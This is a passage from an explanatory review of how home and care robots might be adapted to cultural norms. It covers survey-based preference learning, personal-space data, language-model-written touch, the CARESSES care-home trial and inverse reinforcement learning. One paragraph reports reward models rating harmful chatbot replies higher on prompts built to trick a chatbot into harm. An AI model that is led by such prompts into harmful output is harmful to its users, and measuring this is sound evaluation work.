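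In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with a text model for nine countries, including the United States and China. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and treated the most common answer in each country as its norm. During training, a second model scored each response 1 if it supported the country's norm, -1 if it contradicted the norm, and 0 if it was evasive.

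In every country except South Korea, the single model for all nine matched survey answers more closely than a version trained on example answers. This is encouraging, but the norms used in training came from the same survey as the test, and the researchers did not test a robot. Results were mixed on a separate test of recognising offensive and hateful text. The score rose from 34 to 62 for China and fell from 40 to 39 for the United States.

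Using the most common answer as the norm also ignores everyone who disagrees with it. In the bathroom case, the survey estimates above would make knocking the norm in China, although only about 53% of participants there support it. A robot that entered everywhere would match the preferences of about 56% of people across the two countries, and one that entered in America but knocked in China would match about 59%. Knowing the country helps only a little here because most of the disagreement is within countries.

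A more detailed label could work better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider people who belong to several groups, such as an elderly woman who was born in China and lives in Chicago. Training a separate model for every combination of groups quickly becomes impractical, since ten groups can produce over a thousand combinations. Their method instead trains one system that takes all of a person's memberships into account and is designed to do about as well for each group as Nash learning would for that group alone.

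They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore received about 93% of the best average rating a single policy could give it, up from about 78%. The method requires labels for each person's groups both in training and in use, and small groups need more data. The guarantee covers a group's average, so a Chinese woman who wants the robot to come straight in could still be left waiting. If the labels carry no information about what people want, the method cannot improve on the worst-case limit that Gölz and colleagues found.

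Developers can also group people by what they choose rather than where they come from. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have each user mark short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. Their method assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains that user's marks, refits the rewards, and repeats. It then trains one version of the robot's behaviour for each group. The developer sets the number of groups, and keeping it small makes it practical to check each version before sale. In simulations of walking and running machines, the group versions served users better than a single shared version or a separate one for every user. The method is untested on manners in a home.

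All these methods struggle in households whose members come from different cultures. A chatbot can give two users different answers without either needing to know, but a robot's choice about whether to enter the bathroom can affect everyone in a shared flat. Suppose an American man lives with his Chinese wife and her mother. With a country label, the robot would treat all three the same way, and a label for each person helps only if the robot knows who is in the bathroom. Even then, the others care what the robot does. The wife may want it to go straight in because her mother has fallen before, while her mother would rather wait for her daughter than be found by a machine.

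### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, that works without information about who the raters are. It gives each action a range of possible utilities. One version learns an average and a spread for each action. Training makes the observed choices probable, assuming that each person chooses between two actions by comparing one random draw from each action's range. A wide spread is meant to show that people disagree, and it should remain wide however much data the developer collects.

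They tested the idea on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. They then compared reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. One of the distributional versions did worse, at 32%, when they used the average of its predicted rewards. When they used the low end of the same version's predicted range instead, the figure fell to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%.

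A robot that judged actions this way would tend to knock if some raters strongly objected to it entering and few objected to knocking. But in the invented case, the method could not detect this pattern of objections from one choice per person, because many combinations of average and spread would produce the same 51.4%. The developer would need choices among more options, or several answers from each person.

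Caution can also lead the robot to the wrong choice. If nearly everyone gave entering a moderate rating but a few people strongly objected to being kept waiting, a cautious robot would enter, even if most of the household would rather it knocked. In the mixed household, the robot could tell from the spread in ratings that people like these disagree, but not whether the person inside is one of those who object. It would apply the same caution to all three, including anyone who would prefer quick help.

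### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer could also choose the action that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes research from 2024 that took this approach after proving that a single reward cannot treat diverse groups equitably. The method learns one reward for each group it detects in the data and trains the system to raise the utility of the worst-off group.

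In the invented case, if both groups rate knocking at 0, the worst result from entering is −5 and the worst from knocking is 0, so the robot knocks, as it would under averaging. But the rule would still choose knocking if 99% of people gained 1 from entering and the other 1% lost only slightly more than 0. A small group can in effect veto what almost everyone wants, even if its objection is trivial.

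The rule also requires comparing how well off different groups are, which their choices between actions can't reveal. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two utilities, so adding 10 to all of one group's utilities doesn't change its choice probabilities. Suppose the 30% put knocking at 10 and entering at 5, while the 70% put knocking at 0 and entering at 1. Every choice has the same probability as before, but the 70% are now worse off whatever the robot does, so the rule selects entering, which they prefer.

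The unit is also uncertain, because the model makes a group that answers consistently look as if it cares more than a group that answers carelessly. If participants in one country were more practised at online surveys, they could seem to have more at stake in the bathroom. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises existing methods for generally assuming that everyone expresses preferences with the same strength or reliability.

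The worst-off group in the training data may also have no members in the flat. The robot would then protect absent people, perhaps at the expense of the grandmother, whose wishes are unusual for her group. To protect the worst-off person in the flat, the robot would need to know what each of the three stands to lose that evening.

### Three people and one door

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that most methods for adapting a robot assume a single user. They propose that the robot weigh each person's preferences and reasons as arguments, which start with a score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack one another. The robot's observations also become arguments, so the result can change from moment to moment. They work through a case in which a carer and the person receiving care disagree during a frailty assessment.

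In the bathroom example, suppose "enter" starts with a score of 0.5. The wife's worry about a fall supports it with a strength of 0.8, and her mother's wish for privacy attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The net support of 0.2 raises the score only to 0.52 under the formula that Civit and colleagues use. If the robot then hears a thud and adds a supporting argument with a strength of 0.9, the score rises to 0.77.

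This handles the mixed household better than a national label because it uses what these particular people want and what has just happened. It also lets the family see why the robot acted. But whoever sets up the robot, quite possibly the daughter, still has to choose the starting scores. These affect the decision in the same way as the weights on the two countries at the start of this section. If the mother's wish for privacy had started at 0.9 instead of 0.6, "enter" would have fallen just below 0.5 before the thud.

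## Distance and touch: norms that can be set as numbers

A norm about how close a robot may come to a person seems easier to program than one about when it may enter a bathroom, because engineers can measure distance in centimetres and store the figure as a setting in the robot's software.

### How a planner keeps its distance

A motion planner is a program that compares possible routes and selects the one with the lowest cost. If the cost is just the length of the route, the robot will brush past anyone standing near the shortest one. Engineers can prevent this by adding a penalty for coming close to a person. In a simple version,

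cost = length of the route + w × (D − d)

where d is the closest the route comes to the person, D is the distance the robot should keep, and w sets how far out of its way the robot will go to keep it. The penalty applies only if d is smaller than D.

Suppose a robot is carrying laundry through a living room where someone is standing. The direct route is 4 metres long and passes 50 cm from the person. The route round the sofa is 6 metres long and stays more than a metre away from them, so its penalty score is always 6.

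| D | w | Cost of direct route | Cost of going round the sofa | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 cm | 10 | 5.5 | 6 | Direct |
| 85 cm | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | Round the sofa |
| 85 cm | 5 | 5.75 | 6 | Direct |

Raising the preferred distance D by 20 cm makes the robot go around the sofa, and then halving w, the penalty weight for coming closer than D, returns it to its original route. The norm therefore needs at least two numbers. Surveys of personal space measure something like D, but two societies could agree on a distance and still differ in how much they mind when a robot comes closer.

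Practical planners often use a smoother penalty and add it up along the route, so that staying close for longer increases the total. A vision-language-action model that turns camera images directly into movements has no D for an engineer to change. Its developers would have to use a separate planner for walking, or check the model's movements against a limit.

### Personal space in 42 countries

The largest comparison of preferred distances covers distances between people, not between people and robots. For *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) questioned 8,943 people in 42 countries in 2013. Participants saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. They imagined being A and marked how close B could come while a conversation still felt comfortable. They gave separate answers for a stranger, an acquaintance and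 someone close to them.

Jarrett (2017) reports in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* that Romanians wanted the most space from a stranger, about 140 cm, followed by Hungarians and Saudis. Argentines wanted the least, about 80 cm, and Peruvians and Bulgarians wanted only slightly more. People in England were near the middle, at about a metre. The Romanian figure is the least reliable of these because it comes from only 56 people, 48 of them women.

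These results only partly fit the usual account of personal space, which the anthropologist Edward Hall put forward in 1966. Hall held that southern Europeans, Latin Americans and Arabs stand close together and touch often, while North Americans, northern Europeans and Asians keep further apart. Argentina and Peru fit his account, but Saudi Arabia does not. Europe doesn't divide neatly into north and south either. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, reanalysed the European data and found that people in Portugal and Turkey, like those in Norway and Germany, wanted about a metre or more from strangers, while Russians and Poles preferred to be closer. A developer who set a robot's distances by Hall's categories would get several countries wrong.

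Familiarity can matter more than nationality. Jarrett reports that Romanians were comfortable at about 50 cm from someone they were close to, 90 cm less than they wanted from a stranger. The Romanian and Argentine averages for strangers differ by only 60 cm. Sorokowska and colleagues also found that people in warmer countries preferred less distance from strangers but more from people they were close to. Whether a robot should keep more distance in a warm country than in a cold one would therefore depend on whether its users see it as a stranger or as part of the family, which could change over a year of living with it.

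Sex and age had small effects on average. Women wanted about 4 cm more distance from a stranger than men did, and a 70-year-old wanted about 4 cm more distance from an acquaintance than a 20-year-old did. The difference between the sexes was larger in some countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Most earlier studies instead found that women preferred less distance than men. The drawing did not show whether B was a man or a woman, which may have affected the answers.

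Preferred distances can also change quickly. Croy, Heller and colleagues compared two international surveys, one from two years before the COVID-19 pandemic and one from May and June 2021, with nearly 14,000 responses in total. Preferred distances had grown in every country, and by 54% overall. *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis* (Welsch, Wessels and colleagues, 2021) found that the distances people in Germany preferred during 2020 varied with the infection rate. Infection is an unusual cause, but a manufacturer that stored the 2013 figures in a robot would have needed to revise them within a decade.

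### Standing next to a robot

Some early experiments directly measured how far people stood from robots. *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 12 Germans and 12 people from an Arab cultural background. Each participant imagined a friendly conversation with two Nao robots, which are 56 cm tall, then placed one of them and chose where to stand. The robots were switched on but did not move or speak.

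The Arab participants stood 66 cm from the robots on average, and the Germans 86 cm. Both groups put the two robots about 60 cm apart, so neither group seemed to expect the robots to follow its own culture's habits with each other. In a second study, the robots walked up to people and stopped at 65 or 85 cm. Participants seemed to prefer the distance typical of their own group, but the results were inconclusive.

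The first result agrees with Hall's account, while the Saudi figure from the 42-country survey contradicts it. The two studies may not conflict, since standing beside a knee-high machine is different from marking a scale on paper, and "Arab" covers many countries. But a manufacturer that chose 65 cm for Saudi Arabia would be relying on 12 people and ignoring 198 Saudis who said they wanted more space than people in most other countries did. An adult-sized humanoid might also need a different distance.

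Small samples are common in this field. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and warned that low statistical power and inconsistent methods make the findings hard to generalise. In one of the studies they reviewed, Joosse and colleagues surveyed 86 Americans, 66 Argentines and 29 Chinese people, who watched videos of a virtual robot's approach. As in the bathroom survey, the Americans were older on average than the Chinese, this time by about 13 years.

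### What a national setting would achieve

Preferred distances in the Nao experiment varied widely within each group. The standard deviation, a measure of how much individual preferences typically differ from the group's average, was 20 cm for the Arab participants and 26 cm for the Germans. If the preferences followed a bell curve, about a third of each group would have preferred a distance closer to the other group's average than to their own group's.

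A rough estimate from these figures suggests that a national setting would help only slightly. A robot that stopped 76 cm from everyone, halfway between the two averages, would miss a person's preferred distance by about 20 cm on average. Giving each group its own setting would reduce that error to about 18 cm. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because each person chose a position only once and might have stood elsewhere on another day.

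A national setting would help more where averages are further apart. If individual preferences in Argentina and Romania had a standard deviation of 25 cm, separate settings would reduce the average error from about 33 cm to 20 cm. Nationality would then be a reasonable starting point for a robot that knows nothing else about its users, though still a poor reason to keep the distance fixed. People may also object that cultural defaults stereotype them.

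Letting people adjust the distance solves much of the problem for those who live alone. In a shared kitchen, the planner can add a separate penalty for each person, but a narrow room may have no route that suits everyone. Visitors have no setting, and the robot would have to store something that identifies them to remember one for their next visit. A person with dementia may be unable to use the controls. The robot could instead learn from whether people step back when it approaches, but someone in bed cannot step back, so the robot might wrongly conclude that they are comfortable.

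One distance per person may not be enough either. Eresha and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who disliked a robot moved further away when it looked at them more, while people who liked it did not. *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) studies how robots should approach people and considers height, speed and noise as well as distance. Some tasks also require the robot to ignore the setting, because it cannot hand someone a glass of water or help them out of a chair from a metre away.

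### Touch written for a culture

Touch is harder to describe in numbers because it has a place on the body, a pressure, a speed and a rhythm, and each can change its meaning. Ren and Belpaeme (2025), in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, tested whether language models could choose suitable touches for different cultures. They asked three OpenAI models, all since superseded, to describe how to express 12 emotions by touching a bare forearm or hand. The prompts named Chinese culture, Belgian culture or no culture. For anger, one Belgian version was a swift slap to the back of the hand, and a Chinese version was a quick, firm drag down the arm.

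The 90 participants only read these descriptions. Half read about a robot touching a person and half about a person touching a robot. Among the 36 Chinese and 36 Belgian participants, half of each group read descriptions written for China and half read those written for Belgium. The other 18 participants, whose culture was not specified, read descriptions that named no culture. For each of 36 touches, participants chose an emotion from the list or "none of these", and judged whether the touch was appropriate. Guessing the emotion at random would be right about 8% of the time.

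The table shows the paper's accuracy figures averaged across the 12 emotions. Its last two columns give the share of judgements in which people called a touch inappropriate.

| Culture named in the prompt | Readers | Emotion read correctly | Inappropriate: robot touches person | Inappropriate: person touches robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 25% | 29% | 12% |
| Chinese | Belgian | 10–11% | 40% | 19% |
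| Belgian | Belgian | 21% | 29% | 12% |
| Belgian | Chinese | 10–11% | 35% | 30% |
| None | Unspecified | 23% | 27% | 10% |

When the culture matched, Chinese and Belgian readers both recognised anger, fear, love, sympathy, gratitude and surprise more often than chance. Their accuracy ranged from 20% for gratitude to 59% for anger, both among Belgians. Neither group could reliably recognise pride, envy or embarrassment. Readers recognised at most two emotions when the culture did not match, and their average accuracy was barely better than chance.

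Ren and Belpaeme conclude that language models can adapt touch to a culture, and their results show that descriptions written for one group can confuse another. But the experiment cannot show whether naming a culture works better than leaving it out, because no Chinese or Belgian participant saw the neutral descriptions, which named no culture. The people who did see them read them about as accurately as Chinese and Belgian participants read those written for their own culture. If neutral descriptions worked just as well for everyone, tailoring would only add the risk of choosing the wrong culture.

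Readers in matched groups were more than twice as likely to call a touch inappropriate when the robot initiated it. The test was lenient, since they were told to choose "appropriate" if they could think of any scenario in which the touch would be acceptable. Many found the touches too intimate or unnatural, and they were particularly uneasy when they imagined receiving one. They often rejected touches that they read as anger or love. The models may also have written worse touches for robots to initiate. Ren and Belpaeme suggest that the models may not fully capture people's boundaries around being touched, or that the wording of the prompts may have contributed.

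The results warrant caution for two other reasons. All the questionnaires were in English, which was not the native language of the Chinese or Belgian participants. The researchers also placed no strict moral or social limits on the models, so some of the touches, such as a slap to express anger, were ones that no manufacturer would program into a home robot.

A manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by leaving out expressive touch. Ren and Belpaeme cite earlier research in which people preferred that a robot touch them to help or guide them rather than to express emotion. The robot would still touch people for practical reasons, and they can judge whether its grip feels gentle or humiliating only when it holds them.

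## Care: the CARESSES robot in English and Japanese care homes

Most participants in the studies described so far imagined a robot, saw one on a screen or stood beside one briefly. CARESSES (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support) put a talking robot in care-home residents' bedrooms for up to 18 hours per resident. The European and Japanese research project began in 2017. Its researchers adapted the robot to the culture each resident identified with and tested whether this improved the residents' wellbeing.

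The robot was Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall made by SoftBank Robotics, a partner in the project. Pepper can talk, gesture and show videos, but it cannot help someone out of a chair or hand out medicine. Experts wrote down its assumptions about English, Indian and Japanese people, so anyone can read and dispute them. A general-purpose robot would instead learn its manners from data.

Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) explain the project's reasoning in *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*. They argue that robots for older people follow fixed recipes for what to do and ignore how a particular person would like it done. They want robots to have cultural competence, a nursing term for the ability to give effective care that takes account of people's beliefs, behaviour and needs.

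### How the project stored culture

Specialists in transcultural nursing, the study of care for people from different cultures, first wrote scenes from an older person's day. They then drew up guidelines for the robot from these scenes, from published research and from observations in care homes. *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) gives some examples. In the afternoon, the robot can ask an Indian resident about Hindi films and an English woman whether she belongs to a bridge or book club. When it nods, it moves its head from side to side for Indian residents and up and down for English ones. Each guideline includes an estimate of how likely it is to suit a member of the cultural group.

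One guideline is the same for all three groups. Before entering a bedroom, the robot asks "May I come in?" and acts on the answer. The published example makes no exception for an emergency, the case where American and Chinese ratings differed at the bathroom door.

Programmers stored the guidelines in an ontology, a structured file that lists concepts and the relations between them. Its general layer holds concepts that apply everywhere, for example that watching films is a habit and that films have genres and actors. A cultural layer holds what the experts expect of English, Indian and Japanese people, including topics, ready-made sentences, gestures and the estimates of likelihood. A personal layer is almost empty when the robot meets someone and fills with that person's answers. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021) explains that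 the robot starts with guesses based on the culture a person declares. The robot will still accept preferences that are unusual for that culture.

The general layer has to cover more than the guidelines do. Sgorbissa and colleagues point out that a robot with information only about Bollywood would be of little use to an Indian resident who disliked it and loved Clint Eastwood.

### From Diwali to a prayer room

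*Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot* (Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) gives a sample conversation with an Indian user. The robot chooses topics at random, but it is more likely to choose those that the experts thought likely to interest Indian people. In this conversation, it chooses religion. It mentions the Hindu belief that good karma leads to a rewarding next birth and asks whether the user is Hindu. The user says yes, and the robot stores the answer.

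The robot then moves to a related topic, saying that Diwali, the festival of lights, is popular among Indians around the world, and asks whether the user celebrates any festival. The user loves Diwali, so the robot asks to hear more. When the user describes houses decorated with candles and coloured lights, the robot replies that this is very interesting and asks whether the user would like to get some diyas, the small lamps people light for the festival.

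The robot may have understood little of that description. Language technology was limited at the time, so Bruno and colleagues had proposed that the robot listen only for relevant keywords and check what it had heard with a simple question.

The robot also uses the answer about religion to revise its guesses on other subjects. It infers that the user probably has a puja room (a room for Hindu prayers) at home, and asks whether this is right. It makes these revisions with a Bayesian network, which stores how likely one thing is if another is true, so new information about one changes the estimate for the other.

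Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that an Indian user is Hindu, and that 70% of Hindu users and 5% of others have a puja room. Its first estimate that the user has one is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57

or 57%. If the user says she is Hindu, the estimate rises to 70%, and if she says she isn't, it falls to 5%. In this simple network, the label "Indian" makes no further difference to the guess once the robot knows her religion. But if she never answers, the robot is left with the 57% that it derived from the label.

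The guess about the puja room would also have been a poor one in the project's own trial. Every participant lived in a single bedroom in a care home, so they were unlikely to have a separate room for prayer, whatever their religion.

### The 2019 trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents, and 99 remained after the researchers excluded people who were too frail, too cognitively impaired or likely to be aggressive. Of these, 45 agreed to take part and 33 finished. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness, and only three people said they were against robots in care homes.

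The 33 participants were 82 years old on average. Fifteen identified mainly as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) had set a target of 15 people from each culture. All the Indian participants lived in England, so only three people took part in Japan, far too few to compare the two countries.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. Of those who finished, 12 had the adapted robot, 11 had a control robot and 10 had usual care without a robot. Neither the residents nor the staff knew which robot was the adapted one.

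The control robot used a smaller, general knowledge base and did not know the resident's culture in advance, so it might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both robots began adjusting to the resident's answers, but only the adapted robot applied what it had learned to related topics. If an English resident liked sumo, the adapted robot would guess that she might also enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

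Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. The robot started within about 90 cm of the resident, who could say how close it should be. For safety, it then stayed in place and only turned to face them. Researchers watched over a video link in case something went wrong, and the residents knew this. The robot never had to decide whether to enter a room, how to pass someone in a corridor or where to hold a resident. The trial therefore tested cultural adaptation mainly in conversation and entertainment.

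The table gives Papadopoulos and colleagues' group averages for the start and end of the trial. Only residents who had a robot rated cultural competence, and the first figure for it is from the end of the first week.

| Measure | Adapted robot | Control robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Freedom from emotional limits on daily activities (0–100, higher is better) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
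| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's perceived cultural competence (0–28, higher is better) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

### A robot against no robot

After adjusting for each group's starting level, emotional wellbeing was better with the adapted robot than with usual care (F = 6.614, p = .019). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them. A p of .019 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2 times in 100. The two robot groups combined also did significantly better than usual care (F = 5.128, p = .031). Loneliness and physical health did not differ significantly between groups.

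Most of the difference in wellbeing came from the usual-care group, who had no robot. Their average fell by 15.2 points, while the average with the adapted robot rose by 6.3. The spread of scores in the usual-care group also more than doubled, which suggests that a few of its ten members became much unhappier while the rest changed less. Two people having a terrible fortnight for reasons unrelated to the trial could account for much of the fall. Papadopoulos and colleagues also suggest that some may have been upset because other residents got a robot and they didn't.

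The adapted robot differed significantly from usual care on only one of 12 outcomes, emotional wellbeing. If the outcomes were unrelated, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 21% of the time. The outcomes overlap, so the true figure is lower, but one significant result among 12 is still weak evidence. Comparing both robots with usual care does not independently confirm the result, because that comparison relies on the same ten people.

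The benefit may also have come from having company. Residents with a robot had up to 18 hours of conversation, music, games and video calls to relatives that residents without one did not have. A tablet or a human visitor might have helped as much.

### The adapted robot against the control robot

Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference between the culturally adapted robot and the control robot, so their results don't show that the adaptation helped. At the end, residents rated the adapted robot 22.42 out of 28 for cultural competence and the control robot 21.27. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large more than 40% of the time.

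The trial was too small to rule out an effect of cultural adaptation. The researchers did not choose the number of participants to give it enough statistical power, because nobody knew how large an effect to expect and they had only a few robots. With 12 residents in one group and 11 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. Detecting a real difference of 1.15 points would take roughly 140 residents in each group.

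The gap was slightly wider after the first week, at 1.38 points. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the adapted robot's scores improved more overall, but in their totals the adapted robot's scores rose by 1.59 points and the control robot's by 1.82. Both robots had started adjusting to individuals by then, which may have helped them equally. Residents had also had more time to learn how to use them.

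Cultural adaptation may have helped on one measure of mental health, which records whether emotional problems stopped people from doing their usual activities. Scores fell sharply with the control robot and rose a little with the adapted one. But the measure consists of three yes-or-no questions, so the fall amounts to only nine changed answers among 11 people, and the difference between the robots was not quite significant (p = .066). A similar figure for overall mental health (F = 3.836) is unusable because the researchers present it in their discussion as a comparison between the two robots, while their results table lists it as a comparison between the adapted robot and usual care.

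Even if the adapted robot had clearly done better, the result would have been hard to interpret. The robot had both more detailed material to talk about and better guesses about what each person would like, and either could have made it better company. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that had equally detailed material and began by asking residents or their families what they enjoyed. If that robot did as well, there would be little reason to give it a cultural label.

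### Stereotypes and first guesses

Starting from a cultural label risks stereotyping. The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* describes a care robot that chats to a man about the war because he is British. The Second World War was among the topics the CARESSES robot associated with English residents. The English participants were 84 on average, so many had been children during the war, but a 65-year-old in 2019 would have had no memory of it. Age is a better guide than nationality to whether someone remembers the war, and the researchers had already asked residents their ages.

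Mansouri and Taylor (2023) point out in *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?* that using nationality as a proxy for culture leaves out people such as refugees and religious minorities. They also describe critics' argument that Geert Hofstede's scales, which score countries on traits such as individualism, encourage stereotypes by treating a national average as a description of everyone.

The CARESSES researchers used Hofstede's scales for some of their first assumptions. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) describe a hypothetical Mrs Yamada, aged 75, who asks for a manual when the robot offers to set up a video call. They link her request to Japan's reputation as one of the most "uncertainty avoiding" countries. But many 75-year-olds in other countries would also want instructions before their first video call.

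Some critics doubt that a better list of assumptions would help. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri argue in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics* that culture emerges from what people do and that nobody can explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot. Šabanović, Bennett and Lee called for "culturally robust" robots in 2014. Mansouri and Taylor count Šabanović among a minority of researchers who think culture develops through repeated interaction, including interaction with machines. On this view, a list of what Indian residents enjoy is at best accurate for the time it was made, and living with a robot might change what they enjoy.

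The researchers respond that culture is only a first guess. Bruno and colleagues call national culture a "hint" about a person's identity, and Recchiuto and colleagues say that the robot always asks for confirmation before assuming that a cultural trait applies to someone. If an Indian user doesn't much like films, the robot becomes less likely to mention them. The researchers also asked participants which culture they identified with instead of inferring it from their passports, and half of those who completed the study in England said Indian. However, participants had to choose English, Indian or Japanese as their main culture, which would be awkward for someone equally attached to two.

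This reply is fairly convincing for small talk, where a wrong guess about films wastes a few seconds. The control robot presumably made many such mistakes, yet residents rated its cultural competence almost as highly as the adapted robot's. They may have been polite or forgiving, but nothing in their ratings suggests that the accuracy of the guesses mattered much.

The reply is weaker when the robot acts before it asks. In another of the project's imagined scenes, the robot greets Mrs Christou, a Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20, with a hug, and then asks whether she would like it to call her Kyria Maria ("Kyria" is Greek for "Mrs"). She hugs it back, but a woman who disliked the hug could object only afterwards.

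Sgorbissa and colleagues raise a more serious case. A person lying on the floor may need help, but a robot might conclude otherwise if the person is on a tatami, a Japanese straw mat. If it assumed that a Japanese resident who had fallen was resting, that person could wait a long time for help. A robot should rely on a first guess only where a mistake would do little harm and the person can correct it. When it finds someone on the floor, it should immediately ask whether they need help, whatever their culture, and fetch someone if they don't answer.

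The robot's first guesses also affect what it learns. Suppose it picks one hobby to discuss in each of six sessions, and the cultural label gives bridge a one-in-ten chance each time. An Indian woman who loves bridge then has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of never hearing the robot mention it. If that happens and she doesn't raise the subject herself, the robot will learn nothing that contradicts its guess. Occasionally asking an open question, such as how she likes to spend her afternoons, would help.

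Correction also depends on people being able and willing to answer. The trial excluded residents with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, who may be least able to tell a robot that it is wrong. Manners can also hinder correction. In the project's scene with Mrs Yamada, the robot avoids direct questions out of cultural sensitivity and watches her face instead, although direct questions are its main way of checking a guess. It could mistake a polite smile for agreement.

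Mansouri and Taylor argue that roboticists should keep the idea of culture but define it differently for different jobs. General patterns of behaviour may be enough for a robot that gives shoppers directions, if its designers treat them with caution. A robot that works beside the same person for years needs to take part in habits that the two develop together. A home robot would start without these shared habits and develop them with its user, so the cultural label should matter less each month.

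### From written knowledge to language models

The project's later work keeps the first guess but bases it on more than culture. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) treats ethnicity and culture as two dimensions of diversity among others. It still uses a Bayesian network to connect statements about a group with statements about an individual, which the robot updates through conversation and observation.

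A language model could now replace much of the material that the nursing specialists and programmers wrote by hand. It could discuss topics from far more than three cultures and respond to what someone says about Diwali without relying on a few keywords. But its assumptions would be much harder to inspect. In the CARESSES robot, a critic can look up the estimate that an Indian resident likes Bollywood films and ask the developers to lower it. A language model has no single entry to change. Naming a culture in the prompt can also produce behaviour that people from another culture misread, as Ren and Belpaeme's experiment showed for touch.

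Developers could combine the two by using a language model for conversation and having the robot keep a separate, readable record of what each person has told it. Without that record, a model given only the information that its user is Indian might repeat the same question about Bollywood every morning.

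## Learning values by watching people: an experiment on altruism

Experts wrote the CARESSES robot's starting assumptions. A robot could instead infer what the people around it value by watching how they behave. The main method for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from observed behaviour by assuming that people act roughly to maximise it. This differs from preference learning, which fits rewards to the behaviours people say they prefer.

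Inverse reinforcement learning also aims to do more than behaviour cloning, which copies actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a driver who turns right at a particular intersection. Behaviour cloning learns to turn right there, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for features of the driver's route that explain the turn, so what it learns can also be useful in another town. A home robot might learn from people's behaviour on ordinary days how much they care about privacy and about delay, then use what it learned when a pipe bursts.

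### From actions to rewards

Engineers first record what people do as a set of paths, each a sequence of situations and actions. They describe every situation with features, such as whether a door is shut or how far away the nearest person is. The reward function turns these features into a number using adjustable weights.

To get from behaviour to rewards, engineers need an assumption about how people choose. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this one, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

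probability of a path ∝ e^(total reward along the path)

People who fit this formula usually take a path with a high reward but sometimes take a worse one. The more reward a mistake loses, the less often they make it.

The computer starts with arbitrary weights and finds a policy that suits them, meaning a rule for how to act in each situation. It then calculates how often this policy would lead to each situation and corrects the reward there:

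correction = how often people were in the situation − how often the policy would be

The computer adjusts the weights to raise the reward for situations that people reached more often than the policy does, and to lower it for the others. It then finds a new policy and repeats these steps until the policy reaches each situation about as often as people did.

In the experiment described below, players of a cooking game picked up an onion 2,958 times and gave it away 476 times, or 16%. Suppose there are only two paths, giving and keeping, and both start with a reward of 0. The formula then predicts that players give half the time. The correction is −0.34 for giving and +0.34 for keeping. If the computer applies it in full, the prediction falls to 34%. Further rounds bring it down to 16%, at which point the reward for keeping is about 1.65 higher than the reward for giving. With only two paths,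 the formula is again the Bradley-Terry model.

### Onions for the cook next door

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study in PLOS One, used this method to teach software agents how altruistic two groups of people were. The researchers recruited 190 adults in the United States who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more focused on the group and Whites as more individualistic.

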